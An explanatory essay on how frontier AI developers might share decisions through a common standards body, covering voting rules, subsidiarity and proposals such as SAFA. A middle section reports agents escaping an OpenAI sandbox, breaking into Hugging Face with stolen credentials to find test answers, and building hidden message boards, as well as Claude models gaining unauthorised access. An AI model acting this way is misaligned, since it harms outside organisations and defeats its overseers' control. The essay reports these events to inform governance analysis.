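# Consensus Decisions and Local Autonomy in Agreements Among Frontier AI Developers

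## Parties, layers and terms of an AI governance agreement

In an AI governance agreement, companies or states that develop artificial intelligence promise one another to follow common rules. The rules might cover how members test a model before they release it, what they disclose after an accident, or how fast they build the next model. Such an agreement can give some decisions to a body that acts for all members, but only once they broadly agree, and leave all other decisions to each member.

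Interest in such arrangements grew quickly during 2026, as the staff and then the heads of the largest AI companies said publicly that development was moving too fast. By September, according to press reports, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a joint industry body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

### Parties and layers

Four kinds of party matter. *Frontier developers* are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the time, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Deployers* are organisations that use a developer's model in their own products or work, such as a bank that answers its customers with a chatbot built on OpenAI's model. *States* make the laws that apply to developers and deployers, and can also make agreements with each other. *Outside evaluators* test models or inspect a developer's safety work but are not part of the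 developer. METR, a research non-profit, is the best known. Evaluators have little power so far. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators can inspect and warn but cannot stop anything, while the companies both build and decide, and governments can regulate only within their own borders.

In a simple example, five frontier developers, A to E, compete for the same customers and set up a *common body*, a council on which each has a seat. A also sells access to its model to a hospital, where doctors use it to summarise patient records. This arrangement has three layers: the council, the five members, and the hospital as deployer. The hospital has no seat and has made no commitments to the council. A council decision affects the hospital only if A changes the model, A passes on a duty in its contract, or a legislature writes the duty into law.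 Yet Rosenbacke and colleagues expect any harm to occur first at organisations like the hospital, because these organisations put the models to use.

### Who decides, and by what rule

A *central competence* is a power that the members give to the common body. For example, the five might let the council set the tests that every new model must pass before release. *Reserved autonomy* covers the decisions that the agreement leaves to each member. A would still choose what to build, what to charge and whom to hire. Using a central power can also affect decisions that seem reserved. If a test takes six months to run, it determines how soon A can start selling the model, which A may have thought was its own decision.

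The council needs a rule for deciding matters within its competence. Under *consensus*, a decision passes if no member formally objects, while *unanimity* requires every member to vote for it. People often use the two words interchangeably, and either rule lets a single determined developer block the other four. But the rules produce different results when a member stays silent. If A, B, C and D support a new test and E says nothing, the test passes under consensus and fails under unanimity. To stop it under consensus, E has to object openly, and a company may not want its name attached to the objection.

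The *default* is what applies if the members reach no decision. Suppose E objects to the new test. If the default is that each developer releases models as it sees fit, the objection changes nothing and E gets its way. If the default is that nobody releases a more capable model until the council has agreed on a test, the same objection holds up all five developers, including E. A consensus rule therefore protects the default, which may or may not leave members free to act.

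### Why no developer slows down alone

Suppose A spends six extra months on safety work before it trains its next model. A bears the whole cost, since customers move to B and investors notice. Everyone else gains rather little, because the other four keep building at full speed and a dangerous model could come from any of them. If the other four slowed down too, the six months would improve safety much more, but A could then profit by quietly going ahead. On these assumptions, each of the five does better to carry on whatever the others do, although all of them might prefer that everybody slowed down. This is a collective action problem. Its two-player form is the prisoner's dilemma, a name Axios applied to the AI companies in July 2026 in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

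In June, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or halt development for a while (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The same week, OpenAI wrote that no single laboratory or company should decide the pace, and that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules. Anthropic had also explained why it would not simply stop. It said a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" but would not start the wider deliberation that is missing. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) takes this passage from press coverage.

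### The OpenAI agent incident

Until the summer, most of this was argument about future systems. Then OpenAI lost control of some of its agents, AI models that use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet. It had switched off certain safeguards so that the results would reflect what the models could do. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces the first signs to May, when agents began using an internal software store to communicate with one another. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic at the time. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues' summary of a brief by a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly, the engineers did not understand what the traffic meant until an audit in July. OpenAI wiped the message board the agents had made,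 but they built another within days of the tests restarting.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox through a previously unknown flaw and reached the open internet. They then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the agents were looking for the answers to the test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing. The two models involved were an unreleased research model and the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI describes the actions as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the tests.

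The direct damage was small, but the UN panel concluded that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems. OpenAI's handling of the incident also gives some cause for worry. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company had missed several warning signs. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, conducted an independent investigation, which METR published as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Anthropic had a similar problem. After OpenAI's disclosure, it searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and eventually found four cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

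Hugging Face was harmed, though it had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. This is awkward for the five developers in the example. If A slows down and doubles its precautions, its own agents become less dangerous, but outsiders remain just as exposed to B's agents.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July employees of the leading laboratories published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement. They wrote that the companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They added that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing frontier AI development.

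More than 1,200 people signed the statement within about a day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies. Leo Gao of OpenAI described the collective action problem in a comment under the statement: "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally." John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

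The signatories agreed on what the problem was and asked for tools to address it, but they did not promise to do anything or ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause, with a third party to support it when the time came, rather than a pause itself.

### Amodei's three steps and the replies

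By September some signatories were going further. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend) or monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that the Hugging Face incident had led OpenAI to pause parts of its frontier development.

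On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for the industry to improve its models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next AI, and that he feared a more capable swarm of agents, as misaligned as OpenAI's, could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He wanted companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm it, but he did not call for a halt to training. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

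Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen in order. In the first, each developer admits embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic immediately committed to this without waiting for others. In the second, developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support. In the third, democratic and authoritarian governments coordinate as far as possible. A could take the first step now, but it needs B to E for the second and states for the third, and states have no seat on the council.

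Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the replies came the same day. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Sam Altman of OpenAI followed at half past twelve: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He also committed OpenAI to the first step. In the evening Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said that the details needed working through. His reservation, though politely worded, is important because five competitors would disagree about those details.

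### The objection that the companies are free to slow down

Late that night David Sacks, who had been the White House's AI and crypto czar until March and now chairs the president's council of science advisers, told the companies to go ahead. He argued that they are the frontier, so the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence "is for you to agree not to build it". But he rejected the requests that came with the offer. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks opposed suspending antitrust law, saying this would let the companies form a cartel. He also opposed replacing product liability, the rule that makers answer for the harm their products do, with an approval process. If the companies failed to slow down voluntarily, he added, everyone would know that the campaign was a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season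 trick.

The objection is plainly right that any developer can slow its own training without asking permission, and Anthropic's commitment to the first step shows that a company can act alone when the burden is bearable. But Sacks tells the companies to *agree*, and antitrust law may forbid an agreement among rivals to hold back their products. Within a week, consumers sued several of the companies over their public statements alone. Rosenbacke and colleagues identify the gap in the objection, which is that a company can slow only its own pace and not that of the others.

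His suspicion about motives is harder to dismiss, and opponents of regulation are not the only ones who share it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race to the bottom makes the risks worse, but asks why the industry should police itself. Karpf also observes that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed to slow it. A sincere safety pact and a cartel could look much the same from outside, but they differ in their terms, such as who checks the members and whether the limits bind the leader as tightly as the rest.

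Amodei moved towards legislation. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic and set out principles for a federal law, including a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors. He still rejected a full pause, though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. He also argued that companies should remain liable for harm but that liability alone will not make AI safe, a view that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and shares in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. It is uncertain whether Congress will act. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes federal legislation as largely stalled under President Trump, with a possible opening when Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

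American companies can also slow down for only so long, whatever their council decides. Amodei puts the limit at the length of their lead over China, because a longer delay would let Chinese projects pull ahead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is less worried and argues that the real American advantage is about nine times as much computing power, which a delay of some months would not erase. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slower development, far longer than the lead allows, and so would probably require an international deal. Much of the disagreement is over how long the safety work takes, which nobody knows.

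Anyone who drafts an agreement for A to E therefore has to settle which decisions go to the council, by what rule the council makes them, and what happens when E objects. The drafter also has to settle whom the agreement can bind, since the hospital never signed it and a sixth developer may refuse to, and how to keep the five signatories in when leaving would put one of them ahead.

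## Which powers go to the common body

The council of A to E has only the powers that the five developers hand over, and each developer would rather keep its own. Federations face the same choice when they divide services between a central government and states or towns. A common answer is that the centre should make a decision when much of its effect falls on people outside the member that would otherwise decide, and that members should make decisions that depend on knowledge only they have.

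### Oates's decentralisation theorem

In *Fiscal Federalism* (1972), the economist Wallace Oates compared letting each locality choose its own level of a public service with having a central government provide one level everywhere. Local choice leaves people at least as well off in total, and usually better off, if the service affects nobody outside the locality and the central government cannot supply it more cheaply. Localities want different amounts, so a single level gives some too much and others too little.

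A town meets the first condition when it decides how often to sweep its streets, but not when it decides how much sewage to release into a river, because the sewage harms people downstream who have no vote. Economists call such effects on outsiders spillovers.

The same comparison works for two of the developers, A and B, with safety testing as the service. B's model writes and runs code by itself, so B has more to lose from a faulty release than A does. Suppose that *x* weeks of testing are worth $2*x* million to A and $6*x* million to B, and cost each of them $*x*²/2 million, so that each week costs more than the one before. If each chooses for itself, A tests for 2 weeks and B for 6, because further testing would cost them more than it is worth. A gains $2 million and B gains $18 million, for a total of $20 million. If the council required the same period of both, the best choice would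 be 4 weeks, and the total would fall to $16 million.

Now suppose that each week of testing by either developer also saves other people *s* million. A and B ignore this benefit and still test for 2 and 6 weeks. A council that counts the benefit would set a common period of 4 + *s* weeks.

| Benefit to others per week of testing ($m) | Total if A and B each decide ($m) | Common period set by the council (weeks) | Total under the common period ($m) |
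|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | 28 | 5 | 25 |
| 2 | 36 | 6 | 36 |
| 3 | 44 | 7 | 49 |

The two arrangements tie when *s* is 2, and above that the council does better. This threshold depends on how much the members differ. A week of testing is worth 2 million to A and 6 million to B, so each is 2 million from the average. In this model, central control does better once the benefit to others exceeds that spread (with more members, the standard deviation). If A and B were identical, any spillover would make central control better.

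The council also has better options than setting one period for everybody. When *s* is 2, a minimum of 4 weeks, which leaves B free to do its usual 6, raises the total from 36 million to 38 million. If the council knew enough about each developer to require 4 weeks of A and 8 of B, the total would be 40 million. Much of the loss from central control therefore comes from the council's limited knowledge of each developer.

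These figures are invented, and nobody has measured *s* for real AI models. The calculation also assumes that the council counts benefits to everyone. A council made up only of developers has good reason to count their effects on each other, but less reason to count the harm to Hugging Face or to the hospital's patients.

### The two tests of subsidiarity

The European Union has written a similar idea into law as the principle of subsidiarity. Outside the few fields reserved for the Union, Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union lets it act only if the member states cannot sufficiently achieve the aim themselves and the Union can achieve it better because of the action's scale or effects. The second condition is needed because the Union might do no better at something the member states do badly. Even when both conditions are met, the separate principle of proportionality limits the Union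 to what the aim requires.

Oates's comparison favours neither side at the outset, whereas subsidiarity puts the burden of proof on whoever wants central action. Subsidiarity also lets members object. The Commission, which proposes EU laws, must review a draft law if national parliaments holding a third of their allotted votes (a quarter for proposals on police and criminal justice) think it fails the tests. Parliaments reached the required share in 2012, 2013 and 2016, and the Commission withdrew only the 2012 proposal.

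Slowing down AI development easily passes the test of insufficiency, because a collective action problem keeps developers from doing it adequately on their own. It is less certain that a council would do better, since it might lack the staff, access to models or independence it would need.

### Six powers

If any power has to be central, it is the power to define which models are "frontier", because that definition determines who has all the other duties. If each developer set the threshold itself, it could set it just above its own model, and everybody else would bear the risk. Developers know before anyone else what a new model can do and which benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) have become too easy. The council can ask them for advice, although they are also the companies that the definition binds.

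Dangerous-capability tests check, for example, whether a model could help someone break into computer networks or make a pathogen. If the tests missed a danger, most of the victims would be outsiders. Central testing also saves money, because five companies need not each build the same equipment, and a government is more likely to share classified knowledge of weapons with one body than with five companies. Oates's second condition therefore fails as well. But the developer knows how it trained the model and how to get the best performance out of it, and a tester without that knowledge may underestimate the danger. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, point out a drawback that Oates's model omits: a body with early access to every frontier model would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. It seems sensible for developers to test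 their own models thoroughly and for the council to set minimum testing requirements and repeat the most important tests.

The spillover from incident reporting is information. Anthropic might have missed its own four cases of unauthorised access if OpenAI's disclosure had not prompted it to search. A developer that reports an incident risks embarrassment and lost customers, while its rivals learn from the report without taking that risk, so developers left to themselves will report too little. The council can therefore require prompt reports in a common form. It can leave the first investigation to the company, because even OpenAI's own engineers took weeks to understand what their agents were doing, and an outside official would probably have taken longer.

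The council can accredit auditors, that is, decide who is qualified to inspect a developer, with little loss of local knowledge. If developers could hire anyone they liked, auditors might win business by being lenient, and one lax auditor would make everyone's certificates worth less. Nguyen and colleagues compare companies that fund their own evaluators to securities issuers that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A developer could still choose from the council's list of qualified auditors, since it has to trust the auditor with its secrets.

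It is harder to decide who should approve a release. A bad release can hurt people who never used the model, and a developer that lets anyone download its model cannot take it back. But the developer knows its customers, its safeguards and what it would lose by waiting, and a council that loses nothing by waiting may be too cautious. American officials tried central control in June 2026. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established rules. An approval power needs at least published criteria and a deadline, and it is justified only for the few models that could do great harm to people other than their customers.

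The decision to stop a training run has the largest effects on others and also depends the most on local knowledge. Approval before release can come too late because a model can do harm before then. One of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was an unreleased research model. But outsiders can hardly tell whether a run is going wrong, and a mistaken stop wastes expensive computing time. A council could set the conditions for stopping in advance and leave each developer to carry out the stop. It would then need a way to know when the conditions are met.

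### How the EU AI Act divides the powers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides supervision roughly as this reasoning suggests. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, such as those that OpenAI and Anthropic sell for many uses. National authorities supervise most systems that apply AI to a particular task, such as software that ranks job applicants. A general-purpose model has the same flaws in all 27 member states, so 27 supervisors would repeat the same work, and the most lenient might attract the developers. A hiring system mostly affects applicants in one country, whose authorities know the local labour market and its law.

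The Commission also decides which models get the strictest treatment. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). The Commission can change this threshold and can designate models that fall below it. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model reaches the threshold or the developer learns that it will, and may argue that the model should not be classified as posing systemic risk.

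The developer keeps much of the remaining work, including testing the model, reducing the risks it finds and reporting serious incidents to the AI Office. The Office can run its own evaluation if the developer's information is not enough. A general-purpose model needs no approval before release, but the Commission can later require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Act contains no express power to stop a training run. It set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine developers that breach their duties.

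The line between models and uses is less clear when one company makes both, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The 2024 text already gave the AI Office a role in supervising such products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to put the Office in sole charge of most of them, and of AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. The argument for centralising this power is again about spillovers and cost, because these products reach users across the Union and the Office would already be examining the underlying model.

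### Hassabis's proposal

The United States has no comparable federal law. On 14 July 2026, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis called for an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). US brokers regulate themselves through FINRA under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The AI industry would provide most of the new body's funding. Its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community, who publish models for anyone to use and modify. Hassabis told Axios that independent members should make up the majority.

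The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier-class, regardless of its country of origin or whether its developer published it openly. Models below the thresholds, for example from start-ups or universities, would be exempt. Developers would at first share frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous abilities and signs of deception. It would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories where national security was at stake. Once the testing had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass it before its developer could offer the model in the American market.

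Hassabis deals with the problem of local knowledge by changing who writes the tests over time. Developers would help to write the early tests, which the body would update perhaps every quarter. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. The body would only encourage developers to vet key staff, keep up strong cybersecurity and publish technical details of their models, so those decisions would stay with the developers throughout.

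The plan is vaguest about the body's greatest power. Hassabis writes that it could go as far as coordinating a slowdown among developers "if deemed necessary", but he does not say who would judge this or by what rule. He also leaves open who decides when voluntary testing has worked well enough to become compulsory. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now directs research at the non-profit LawZero, saw the practical case for starting with voluntary testing but demanded a precise timetable for making it compulsory.

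The idea still won wide support. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and Altman and Musk called it thoughtful. Even David Sacks, who usually opposes technology regulation, saw merit in it and preferred it to direct government regulation.

Others agreed that a central body should hold some powers but proposed a different body. Amodei preferred a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with authority to block unsafe models. In June OpenAI had published a blueprint. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), it would strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing centre in the US Department of Commerce, turn several state AI laws into federal law, and then stop the states from making their own. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) would let a federal regulator set standards and raise them,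 but never lower them. It would also add an emergency power to intervene when a threat develops faster than the standards, subject to prompt court review.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The White House took up a version of Hassabis's plan. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for a body under SEC oversight. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the proposal went no further because a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had also reportedly advised President Trump against an industry standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

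OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight. SAFA would therefore follow FINRA's model without the federal supervisor or the law that makes FINRA's rules binding.

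李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of that story, lists four planned functions for SAFA. It would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, certify independent auditors, and spell out how developers should carry out their voluntary safety promises. Members could hand over most of these powers with little loss of local knowledge. The list does not include approving releases or stopping training runs, and Stan notes that the plan's enforcement powers remain undefined.

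The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI already does some testing, but some members doubted that it had the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to add more. The group also had not settled how the two would divide the work. CAISI could keep the tests that need classified knowledge, with SAFA responsible for the published methods and the auditors.

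CAISI is an unpredictable partner, however. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) described a dispute in May over whether the Commerce Department or the national security agencies should handle advanced testing. CAISI had just announced new testing deals with developers, and within days its staff were ordered to take the web page down. Its director resigned in July after three months and left no permanent successor (Stanciuc, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). In August the administration told a handful of companies that it would not publish its framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry worries that companies outside the briefing might stay away because they knew too little about the reviews.

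SAFA's coverage is also unsettled. It would set the criteria and benchmarks that decide which models need evaluation, but its membership rules were still open in September. 李 reports that the planners did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round, though SAFA's standards might apply to them once their models became capable enough. Their absence could leave a large gap in coverage. Hassabis warned in July that open-source models could have dangerous cyber capabilities, and even biological and nuclear ones, within 18 months, beyond any government's control. The same month, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Kahn describes as almost equal to the best American models. Kahn adds that even compulsory testing for the American market would not cover a model that another government builds for its own military.

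In late September the three companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They were still discussing candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and METR's founder, Beth Barnes. The working group had not yet approached all the candidates.

### Who defines the frontier

If the leading developers run the body that defines "frontier", they can choose a definition that suits them. A low threshold would burden smaller rivals with tests and delays that a large company can easily bear. Benchmarks that favour one kind of model could keep a competitor out of the class, and so out of writing the rules. In September, Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails, and said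 the dispute was about who writes them and whose interests they protect.

FINRA's record partly supports the worry. Kahn cites a former FINRA head of enforcement who said its fines were too low and that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. When FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", it labelled none in the first year, although the consultancy SLCG found at least 13 that seemed to qualify. These cases show leniency towards members rather than hostility to newcomers, but a body run by incumbents could easily show both.

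Hassabis answers that the exemption protects small developers and that the class is open to anyone whose model meets the benchmarks. He even expects developers to want the label for its prestige. This is a fair reply for start-ups and universities, because the burden would fall first on the largest companies. It is less reassuring for a company like Cohere, which would come under the rules just as it became a serious competitor. And since benchmarks become outdated, the body would have to keep choosing new ones, so it would always retain the power to define the frontier.

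An independent majority on the board would help. FINRA requires public governors to outnumber those from the industry, but Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which the public members' own conflicts of interest gradually pull the board away from public priorities. They would rather separate the functions and their funding. Only neutral, non-industry funds would pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and institutions with a record of public service, such as the research organisation RAND, would carry out the evaluations. Companies would also commit money and access to their models together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

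This is the most convincing of the replies because it takes the definition away from the companies that have most to gain from it. It is also the hardest to achieve, since someone without a stake in AI has to pay and the developers have to accept standards they did not write. ARI's proposal to let a federal regulator set the standards would achieve much the same, but it needs Congress. The three companies can start SAFA without a disinterested funder or Congress. That is its practical advantage, but it will also make Gomez's complaint hard to answer.

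## How consensus, unanimity and majority rules decide

Once A to E have given their council a power, they need a procedure for using it. In most councils, a member makes a proposal, others object, the proposer amends it, and the council decides. The decision rule applies only to the last step, but members know it from the start, so it also affects how they bargain.

### From proposal to decision

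Suppose A proposes that every new model be tested for hacking ability for six weeks. D wants a shorter test, and E, which has a release planned for next month, objects to any delay. A cuts the test to four weeks, which satisfies D but not E.

Under consensus or unanimity, E can still stop the proposal, so A has to offer more, perhaps an exemption for E's next model. Under a *qualified majority* rule, a proposal passes with a set share of votes above one half. If four votes out of five are enough, the others can adopt the four-week test without E. If three are enough, A could have ignored D as well and kept the full six weeks with the votes of B and C. The lower threshold produces a stricter test here because A has to make fewer concessions, but it would also let three careless developers impose a weak one.

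The drafter also has to decide how to treat members who are absent or abstain. The World Trade Organization (WTO) decides by consensus but counts only objections from members present at the meeting, so an absent member cannot block a decision (Naidu, 2026, *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO*). Under a two-thirds majority rule, suppose A, B and C vote yes, D votes no and E abstains. The proposal fails if the threshold applies to all members, since 60% support it, but passes if the threshold applies to votes cast, since 75% are in favor.

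Majority rules can give members different weights. In the Council of the European Union, most proposals need the support of 55% of the member states, and these must contain 65% of the Union's population. Developers could weight votes by computing power. Suppose A has 40 votes, B has 25, C has 15, and D and E have 10 each, and a proposal needs 65. A and B can then pass anything by themselves, while the other four together have only 60 votes, so A has a veto even under a nominal majority rule. Also requiring the support of at least three members would stop A and B from deciding alone but would leave A's veto in place. Giving A this much power can be defended, since a limit on development means little if the largest developer ignores it. But A may also have the most dangerous models, and it could veto the limits that matter most.

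### Rough consensus

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, lets a decision go ahead over an objection if the group has properly dealt with the objection. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014; RFC 7282) explains how this "rough consensus" is supposed to work.

The chair of a working group asks whether anyone cannot live with a proposal, and why, rather than whether everyone agrees with it, because someone will always prefer a different one. The group then examines the reasons and may change the proposal or persuade the objector that the problem is tolerable. It may also conclude that the flaw is real but not worth fixing. In that case the chair can declare rough consensus even though the objector is still dissatisfied, but must give the objector a reasoned explanation. The objector can appeal.

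Consensus depends on whether the group has answered the objections, not on how many people are on each side. If a hundred participants support a protocol and five object that it will congest the network, there is no consensus until someone answers their objection. Once the group has answered an objection, the chair may go ahead with only a handful of active supporters, even if the objector recruits a hundred colleagues to repeat it. Chairs sometimes ask the two sides to hum instead of raising their hands. The hum gives the chair an idea of where to begin the discussion, and people are unlikely to mistake it for a vote count.

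Resnick also rejects two common ways of reaching agreement. In one, a minority with a sound objection gives up because it is tired of arguing. In the other, two members drop sound objections to each other's proposals, and both flaws go into the standard. Competitors who meet regularly would find such trades especially tempting.

Under rough consensus, E could no longer veto the hacking test, but the council would still have to answer its objections. If E pointed out that the test does not let models use software tools, and so would miss their most dangerous abilities, the council would have to respond before going further. If E complained that a four-week delay would lose it customers, the council could acknowledge this and proceed.

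Rough consensus depends on the chair's judgment. An IETF chair judges whether a design meets its technical requirements, and nobody has to adopt the resulting standard. A chair who could make E delay a product would have far more power, and E would have reason to contest every close call. Even in the IETF, working groups were drifting back towards counting heads, which was part of Resnick's reason for writing. Rough consensus therefore looks better suited to designing a test than to deciding whether a model has failed it badly enough to be kept off the market.

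Some WTO members want similar limits on objections to adding a smaller group's agreement to the WTO's rules. Naidu reports that Argentina would require an objecting country to give written reasons, cite a vital national interest and carry the burden of proof. India and the African Group, among others, defend the present rule, under which a formal objection blocks the addition whatever the objector's reasons. Requiring reasons has little effect unless somebody can reject bad ones, and whoever can do so partly controls the veto.

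### Buchanan and Tullock's two costs

*A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of Buchanan and Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), is the classic account of how many members of a group should have to agree to a decision. Buchanan and Tullock imagine a person choosing a voting rule before knowing which decisions will come up. This person expects two kinds of cost. *External costs* come from decisions the group takes against the person's interests, and they fall as the rule requires more people to agree. They are zero under unanimity because the person can block any decision. *Decision-making costs* are the time and effort of reaching agreement, including the value of good bargains the group never strikes, and they rise as more people have to agree. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs.

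The following invented figures show the calculation for one of the five developers.

| Votes needed | Cost of being outvoted ($m a year) | Cost of reaching agreement ($m a year) | Total ($m a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

Four votes out of five is the best rule here. If the decisions mattered five times as much, every figure for being outvoted would be five times as large, and unanimity would be best, at 12 million against 14 million for four votes. If they mattered a quarter as much, three votes would be enough. The same council can therefore sensibly use different rules for different powers.

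The jump between four votes and five occurs because the bargaining changes. When any four votes will do and one member asks too much for its vote, the others can seek another member's vote instead. When all five must agree, every vote is essential, so each member can try to extract most of the gain for itself. In another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock give the example of towns where a landowner's request to depart from the zoning rules fails if 20% of the neighbours protest. Consent from 80% is much easier to get than consent from everyone, because no single neighbour can hold out for payment. For the same reason, getting three votes on a council of five is easier than getting all three on a council of three.

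Members can also decline to give the council the power. Suppose that when each developer decides for itself, the others' choices cost this developer 7 million a year. It would then accept central control under a four-vote rule, which costs it 6 million, but would prefer no central control to a three-vote rule or unanimity. Whether a developer will hand over a power depends partly on the voting rule that comes with it.

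*The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* (2026) objects that the sum of the two costs need not have a single low point in the middle. The best choice may be unanimity or leaving the matter to individuals, and sometimes several majority sizes are equally good. Applying the theory to AI developers is also difficult because nobody knows either cost curve. The theory still helps explain why a developer might reasonably insist on a veto over one matter and accept a majority vote on another.

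Unanimity also protects a developer less than the zero in the table suggests. It protects A from the council's decisions, but not from B's escaped agents. Buchanan and Tullock recognise that to be safe from everyone else's actions, a person would need a veto over private decisions as well as collective ones. For A, that would mean B needs A's permission to release a model.

### How often a proposal passes

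A unanimity rule can block proposals that each developer is likely to accept. If each of five developers independently accepts a typical proposal with probability 0.9, all five accept it with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. Exactly four accept it with probability 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or 33%, so a rule that needs only four votes passes the proposal 92% of the time.

A ten-member council would pass the same proposal only 35% of the time if it required unanimity, but 93% of the time if it required eight votes. To pass nine in ten proposals unanimously, each member would have to accept a proposal with a probability of about 0.99, so a large council that requires unanimity needs proposals that almost no member dislikes.

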